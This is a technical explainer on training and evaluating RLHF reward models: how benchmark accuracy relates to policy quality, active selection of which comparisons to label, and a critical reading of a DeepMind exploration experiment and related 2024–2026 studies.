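- In *R-Align* (2026), accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.37 with policy quality, while a score that also checks the judge's reasoning reached 0.95. The accuracies were all between 73% and 76%.
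- In *PRMB* (2026), which covers counselling conversations, the rank correlation with best-of-n results was 0.63 for *RewardBench 2* and 0.70 for the study's own benchmark. The reported p-values imply only nine reward models, far too few to show that one benchmark predicts better than the other.
- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that a benchmark built around individual users' preferences predicts both best-of-n and PPO results better than general benchmarks do.

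Sampling error in the benchmark may explain part of a low correlation between measured accuracy and policy quality, especially when the reward models have similar true accuracies. Suppose those true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and each measured accuracy has an independent standard error of 1.4 points, as it would with separate sets of 1,000 pairs. Even if true accuracy predicted policy quality perfectly, the expected correlation would be only about $1/\sqrt{1+1.4^2}$, or 0.58.

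### From fifty models to unlimited responses

Liu and colleagues point out in their survey that training a reward model and ranking language models use the same kind of paired comparisons. In both cases, close competitors are hard to tell apart and the highest score is probably too high.

The precision of a leaderboard doesn't carry over to reward models, because a response that the policy generates during training has no votes. A leaderboard score is also an average over many prompts, so it doesn't show which of two answers to a particular prompt is better. Selection is a bigger problem for reward models than for leaderboards, since a policy searches far more than 50 candidates.

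A few labels could affect a reward model even more than they affect a leaderboard, as in the earlier example where a single label determined the weight of one feature. Huang, Shen and colleagues didn't test reward models or policies. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University who was not involved in the study, told MIT News that learning how few preferences could change a fine-tuned model's behaviour might lead to more thoughtful ways of collecting them.

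## Experiments on choosing which comparisons to label

Some labels provide much more information about the reward than others. If developers could predict which comparisons would be most informative, they could get the same results from a much smaller dataset. A Google DeepMind team matched the results of 200,000 ordinary labels with fewer than 20,000, but most other teams have found much smaller gains.

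### What makes a comparison informative

With a linear reward, a comparison contributes Fisher information $p(1-p)\,zz^\top$, where $z$ is the difference between the two responses' features and $p$ is the chance that a rater prefers the first. Let $M$ be the sum of these contributions over the labels in hand. If the reward has two weights, their joint confidence region is an ellipse with an area proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det M}$. One more label multiplies the determinant by

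$$1+p(1-p)\;z^\top M^{-1}z.$$

The factor $z^\top M^{-1}z$ is the squared standard error of the pair's estimated reward gap. A label is therefore most informative when the outcome is uncertain and the estimate of the reward gap is imprecise.

Suppose the estimated weights are 1 and 0, with independent standard errors of 0.2 and 1. The table shows how much one label would shrink the confidence region.

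| How the responses differ | Predicted preference | Standard error of the gap | Region shrinks by |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1 in the well-known feature | 73% | 0.2 | 0.4% |
| By 1 in the poorly known feature | 50% | 1.0 | 11% |
| By 4 in the well-known feature and 1 in the other | 98% | 1.3 | 1.4% |
| Hardly at all | 50% | 0 | 0% |

The last row shows why choosing pairs with a predicted preference of 50% isn't enough. Raters may split evenly on two nearly identical responses, but their labels don't help estimate either weight. An uneven pair can also be more informative than an even one. If a single feature has a weight of 1, a comparison becomes more informative as the responses differ more in that feature, until about 92% of raters would prefer the same response.

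### Choosing a whole batch

Developers usually send comparisons to raters in batches. A D-optimal design is the batch that maximizes $\det M$. With many features, the confidence region is an ellipsoid, and *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that its volume shrinks as the determinant grows. Developers have to choose the pairs together because the pairs provide overlapping information. In the example, a second label on the best pair would shrink the region by 9%, not 11%.

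Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, applied this idea to reward models as follows:

1. Fit a reward model to the labels in hand.
2. For every candidate pair, take the features from the network's last layer before the score, and use the current scores to estimate $p$.
3. Choose the batch with the largest determinant.
4. Collect the labels, retrain the network and repeat.

There are too many possible batches of 125 pairs from 20,000 to check them all, so in step 3 the team assumed the whole pool was labelled, calculated how quickly the determinant would fall as each pair's weight was reduced, and kept the pairs with the largest effect. This is fast, but it scores each pair separately, so it can select several with overlapping information.

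One study compared eight selection rules, using responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and gold reward models as labellers. Reward models trained on pairs chosen by the D-optimal rules ranked responses more accurately for the same number of labels, and their results varied less between runs. Choosing the pairs with predicted preference probabilities closest to 50%, or the pairs with the largest predicted reward gap, worked less well. Smaller batches helped the D-optimal rules, presumably because each choice could then use a more recent reward model. The study tested the reward models with best-of-500 sampling but didn't use them to train policies.

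The advantage of selecting comparisons over choosing them at random should shrink as labels accumulate, since random pairs eventually cover every feature too. *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) reports an example from outside language modelling. On a dataset with just ten features, D-optimal selection beat random selection only for batches of fewer than 100 comparisons.

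### Choosing pairs for the policy

D-optimal design reduces uncertainty about all the weights, including those that hardly affect the policy. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derived a criterion that takes the policy into account. For a DPO policy trained on $n$ labels, they proved that the loss under the KL-penalised objective is of order

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(F\,\Sigma^{-1}\big)$$

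once $n$ is large enough. Here $\Sigma$ is the average of $zz^\top$ over the chosen pairs, and $F$ measures how strongly each weight affects the policy's probabilities. They also proved a lower bound of the same form, so no other way of learning from those pairs can do better by more than a constant factor, on average over a range of problems.

Suppose an error in one feature's weight adds nine times as much to the policy's loss as an equal error in the other's. If raters split evenly on all the pairs, a D-optimal design divides the labels equally between the two features. The policy criterion assigns three quarters of the labels to the first feature and reaches the same loss with 20% fewer labels.

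The ideal design depends on the best policy, which nobody knows beforehand, so Han and colleagues used the reference policy instead. In simulations, this worked almost as well as the ideal design. Comparing the reference policy's most common responses worked badly, and extra labels barely helped.

They also tested the method on Anthropic's human-labelled comparisons with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, selecting 50% or 60% of a pool of 160,800 pairs. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the resulting policies won more often than policies trained on an arbitrary selection of the same size. This is useful evidence because people supplied the training labels, but the two datasets must have shared many pairs, since each contained at least half the pool.

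### The Google DeepMind experiment

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* tested choosing which comparisons to label while continually updating the policy, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback simulated the human rater. Each of 200,000 training prompts could supply one comparison. The team measured success by how often the simulated rater would prefer the trained policy's answers to the starting model's on 1,000 other prompts.

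They compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Responses compared | When the policy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Two from the starting model | After all the labels are in |
| Periodic RLHF | Two from the latest policy | Every 25,600 labels, with training restarted |
| Online RLHF | A random two of 16 from the current policy | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed exploration | The two of 16 with the most uncertain outcome | After every 64 labels |

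The last algorithm measures uncertainty by adding 100 small heads to the reward model. Each head combines two networks that take the language model's features as input. One keeps its random starting weights, and the other is trained on the labels. With enough relevant labels, the trained network compensates for the random one, so the heads make similar predictions. On unfamiliar responses, where such labels are scarce, the random networks make the heads' predictions differ, whereas the members of an ordinary ensemble may all make the same mistake.

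Sixteen responses form 120 pairs. For each pair, every head predicts the probability that the first response wins, and the algorithm sends the rater the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. The variance is zero if all the heads predict 50%, and 0.09 if half predict 20% and half predict 80%. The average is 50% in both cases, so a rule based only on the average would treat the two pairs alike.

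In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched offline RLHF with 200,000. This is the measured result, a gain of more than ten times.

### The projected thousandfold gain

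The team also projected that a million labels would match a billion offline ones. To get this figure, they fitted each algorithm's win rate with the curve

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\Big(\frac na\Big)^{-b}$$

and extended both curves. The offline curve has to extend 5,000 times beyond the largest dataset in the experiment.

The projected gain is very sensitive to the exponents. A tenfold gain at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold gain at a million imply that $b$ is about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline RLHF. If $b$ were only 1.8 times as large, the gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The formula also assumes that both win rates approach 100%. If the offline curve flattened sooner, as the square-root-logarithm law for fixed datasets would suggest, the gain could be more than a thousandfold. The projection is a reason to run a bigger experiment, but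 it isn't a reliable estimate of how many labels a developer would save.

### Online collection or better selection?

The tenfold gain combines several changes. Online collection alone should help because raters compare responses that the current policy produces, which improves coverage as the policy changes. Selecting which comparisons to label should make each label more informative. The team concluded that both bring large gains, but its tenfold figure compares the complete method with offline RLHF and doesn't show how much each change contributed.

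The online algorithms also trained the policy differently. In addition to the labelled pair, they learned from the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest among the 16, while offline RLHF used random pairs. They added a small positive number to every reinforcement signal. Without this "affirmative nudge", performance eventually collapsed. A lower learning rate prevented the collapse but gave worse results.

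Comparing online RLHF with information-directed exploration is therefore the best test of selection, because the two methods train the policy in nearly the same way. The comparison with periodic RLHF is less informative at small sample sizes. Periodic RLHF collects the same kind of data as offline RLHF for its first 25,600 labels, so it can't have had any advantage over offline RLHF at 20,000 labels.

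### Smaller gains elsewhere

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* reports gains of two to five times from earlier active methods, on narrower sets of prompts. Some tests have found no gain. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters using online DPO. In one version, they labelled random pairs from the current policy. In the other, they chose the prompts with the most varied responses, then the pairs with the largest predicted reward gap. The selected pairs gave no consistent improvement in win rate, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

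This is a fair warning about cost, but the selection rule was poor by the standard of Fisher information. A large predicted gap means that the outcome is nearly certain, so the label should add little. The result also isn't evidence against online collection, because both versions were online. Oh and colleagues found that selection sometimes made training more stable. When they trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, the model lost much of its general ability in some runs with random pairs but in none with selected pairs.

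Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, changed how the policy generates responses. Their method adds a bonus proportional to $\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1}z}$, where $V$ is the sum of $zz^\top$ over past comparisons plus a small constant term. Pessimism subtracts essentially the same quantity, and subtracting it makes sense when no more labels will be collected. If another round of labeling will follow, trying an uncertain response is worthwhile because raters can correct any mistake.

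After three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter model, the method won 74.1% of comparisons on prompts like those used in training, against 72.5% for online DPO without a bonus and 73.2% for the best earlier exploration method. On more general prompts, the win rates were 92.8%, 91.2% and 92.4%, respectively. The training labels and these win rates both came from a reward model.

### Pairs built from the best of several responses

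Another way to make pairs more informative is to generate $N$ responses, have a judge pick the best and pair it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, showed that this changes the reward the model learns. In a simplified version where the rejected response is an independent draw, the learned gap between two responses is approximately

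$$(N-1)\log\frac{F}{F'},$$

where $F$ and $F'$ are the shares of the original model's responses that are no better than each of the two. For responses at the 90th and 80th percentiles, the gap is 0.12 with $N=2$ and 1.77 with $N=16$. The order is right in both cases, but the size of the gap depends on $N$ as well as on what people prefer. A policy trained with a KL penalty would need a different β for each.

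Larger gaps make it easier to learn the right order from few pairs. But the chosen responses are all near the top, so few comparisons connect the responses in the middle. In synthetic data, $N=8$ did better than $N=2$ on small datasets but was up to 10 points less accurate with 131,072 pairs. On real prompts, with a reward model as the judge, 2,048 pairs built with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs built with $N=2$.

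This uses a quarter as many pairs but twice as many generated responses. It may not save human labels either. A knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons to find the best of 16 responses, or about 31,000 for the whole dataset. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that it takes four, but that is the number of rounds. The method saves labour only if a person can pick the best of 16 much faster than by making 15 comparisons, which is more plausible for images than for long answers.

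### Recording how strong a preference is

*ResponseRank* gets more information from each pair by using signals of how strong the preference was. It ranks a group of comparisons from strongest preference to weakest, then trains the reward model to score the preferred response higher in each pair, with reward gaps that follow the ranking. The method uses only the order of the signals, and only within groups where a signal means roughly the same thing. For example, it can compare one annotator's response times with each other without assuming that all annotators work at the same speed.

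In MultiPref, agreement among each pair's four annotators was a useful sign of how strong the preference was. Using it raised the score on *RewardBench 2* by 3 percentage points and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. Response times didn't help, and annotators' own ratings of strength improved the score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. The reduction in pairs therefore depended on having four labels for each pair. The experiment doesn't show whether labeling four times as many pairs once each would have worked better.

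### Large reward gaps

Online collection may also help with a problem in the theoretical bounds, where the number of labels needed grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Suppose one response's reward is 8 higher than another's. Only about one rater in 3,000 would prefer the worse response, so estimating the gap directly with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 11,900 labels. If three intermediate responses divide the gap into steps of 2, about 610 labels in total are enough. An online algorithm can produce such steps naturally, because it compares each policy's responses with others of similar quality.

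According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2025 method called POPO has a guarantee without the exponential factor. It adds a bonus for responses likely to beat those from a second policy that supplies opponents. The guarantee measures loss as the difference between the best policy's win rate and the learned policy's win rate against the same opponents. This loss can't exceed 1 per comparison, however large the reward gap, so some of the improvement comes from measuring loss differently. Zhang and colleagues' proven bound for their own method still has an exponential factor.

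### Confidence intervals after adaptive choice

Ordinary confidence intervals can be wrong when earlier labels determine which pairs get more labels. Suppose two responses would each beat a third response 50% of the time. A developer collects ten labels comparing each with the third and drops the one with fewer wins. The dropped response's recorded win rate will average 41%, and the error will remain because that response gets no more labels.

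Some intervals allow for this. Zhang and colleagues give one for linear rewards that holds for every pair and at every stage of collection, but it is much wider. With ten features and a hundredfold increase in $V$ in every direction, the usual multiplier of 1.96 becomes at least 7.2, not counting an unspecified constant and a factor for lopsided pairs. In their experiments, they replaced the theoretical width with a simple scaling rule, which has no such guarantee.

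Han and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing all the pairs before seeing any labels. Their method can't use early labels to choose later pairs, but it suits how companies usually send comparisons to annotators. A developer who prefers adaptive collection can still measure the final policy properly by collecting fresh labels on randomly chosen prompts.

### Uncertain pairs and disagreeing raters

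Another objection is that a model may be uncertain about a pair because people disagree about it. This is a serious problem for a rule that selects pairs with predictions near 50%, because more labels will never move an evenly split pair away from 50%. Rules based on the variance between heads, or on the standard error of the reward gap, are less vulnerable because their measure of uncertainty falls once there are enough labels to establish that raters are evenly split, and they then select other pairs.

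That answer assumes that labels on the selected pairs are as reliable as any others, but annotators may make more mistakes if those pairs are confusing. Random mistakes on a quarter of close pairs quadruple the number of labels needed, so selection would have to make each label four times as informative to compensate.

Choosing the annotator as well as the pair could help. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes methods that do this by estimating how closely each person's choices follow the reward. The risk is that these methods will rate someone with unusual tastes as unreliable and stop selecting them.

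### Simulated raters and real ones

The DeepMind team defends its simulated rater, Gemini 1.5 Pro, by arguing that it is much larger than the policy, so its choices are more complex than anything the policy could represent. But a larger simulator is still far more regular than a group of people. The team also used it to evaluate the policies trained on its labels, as earlier experiments did with gold reward models.

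An automated rater also returns labels immediately. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, and the policy can't generate the next responses until the current ones have been labeled. With human raters, a developer would need to keep people on call throughout training or use larger batches and lose some of the benefit of online collection.
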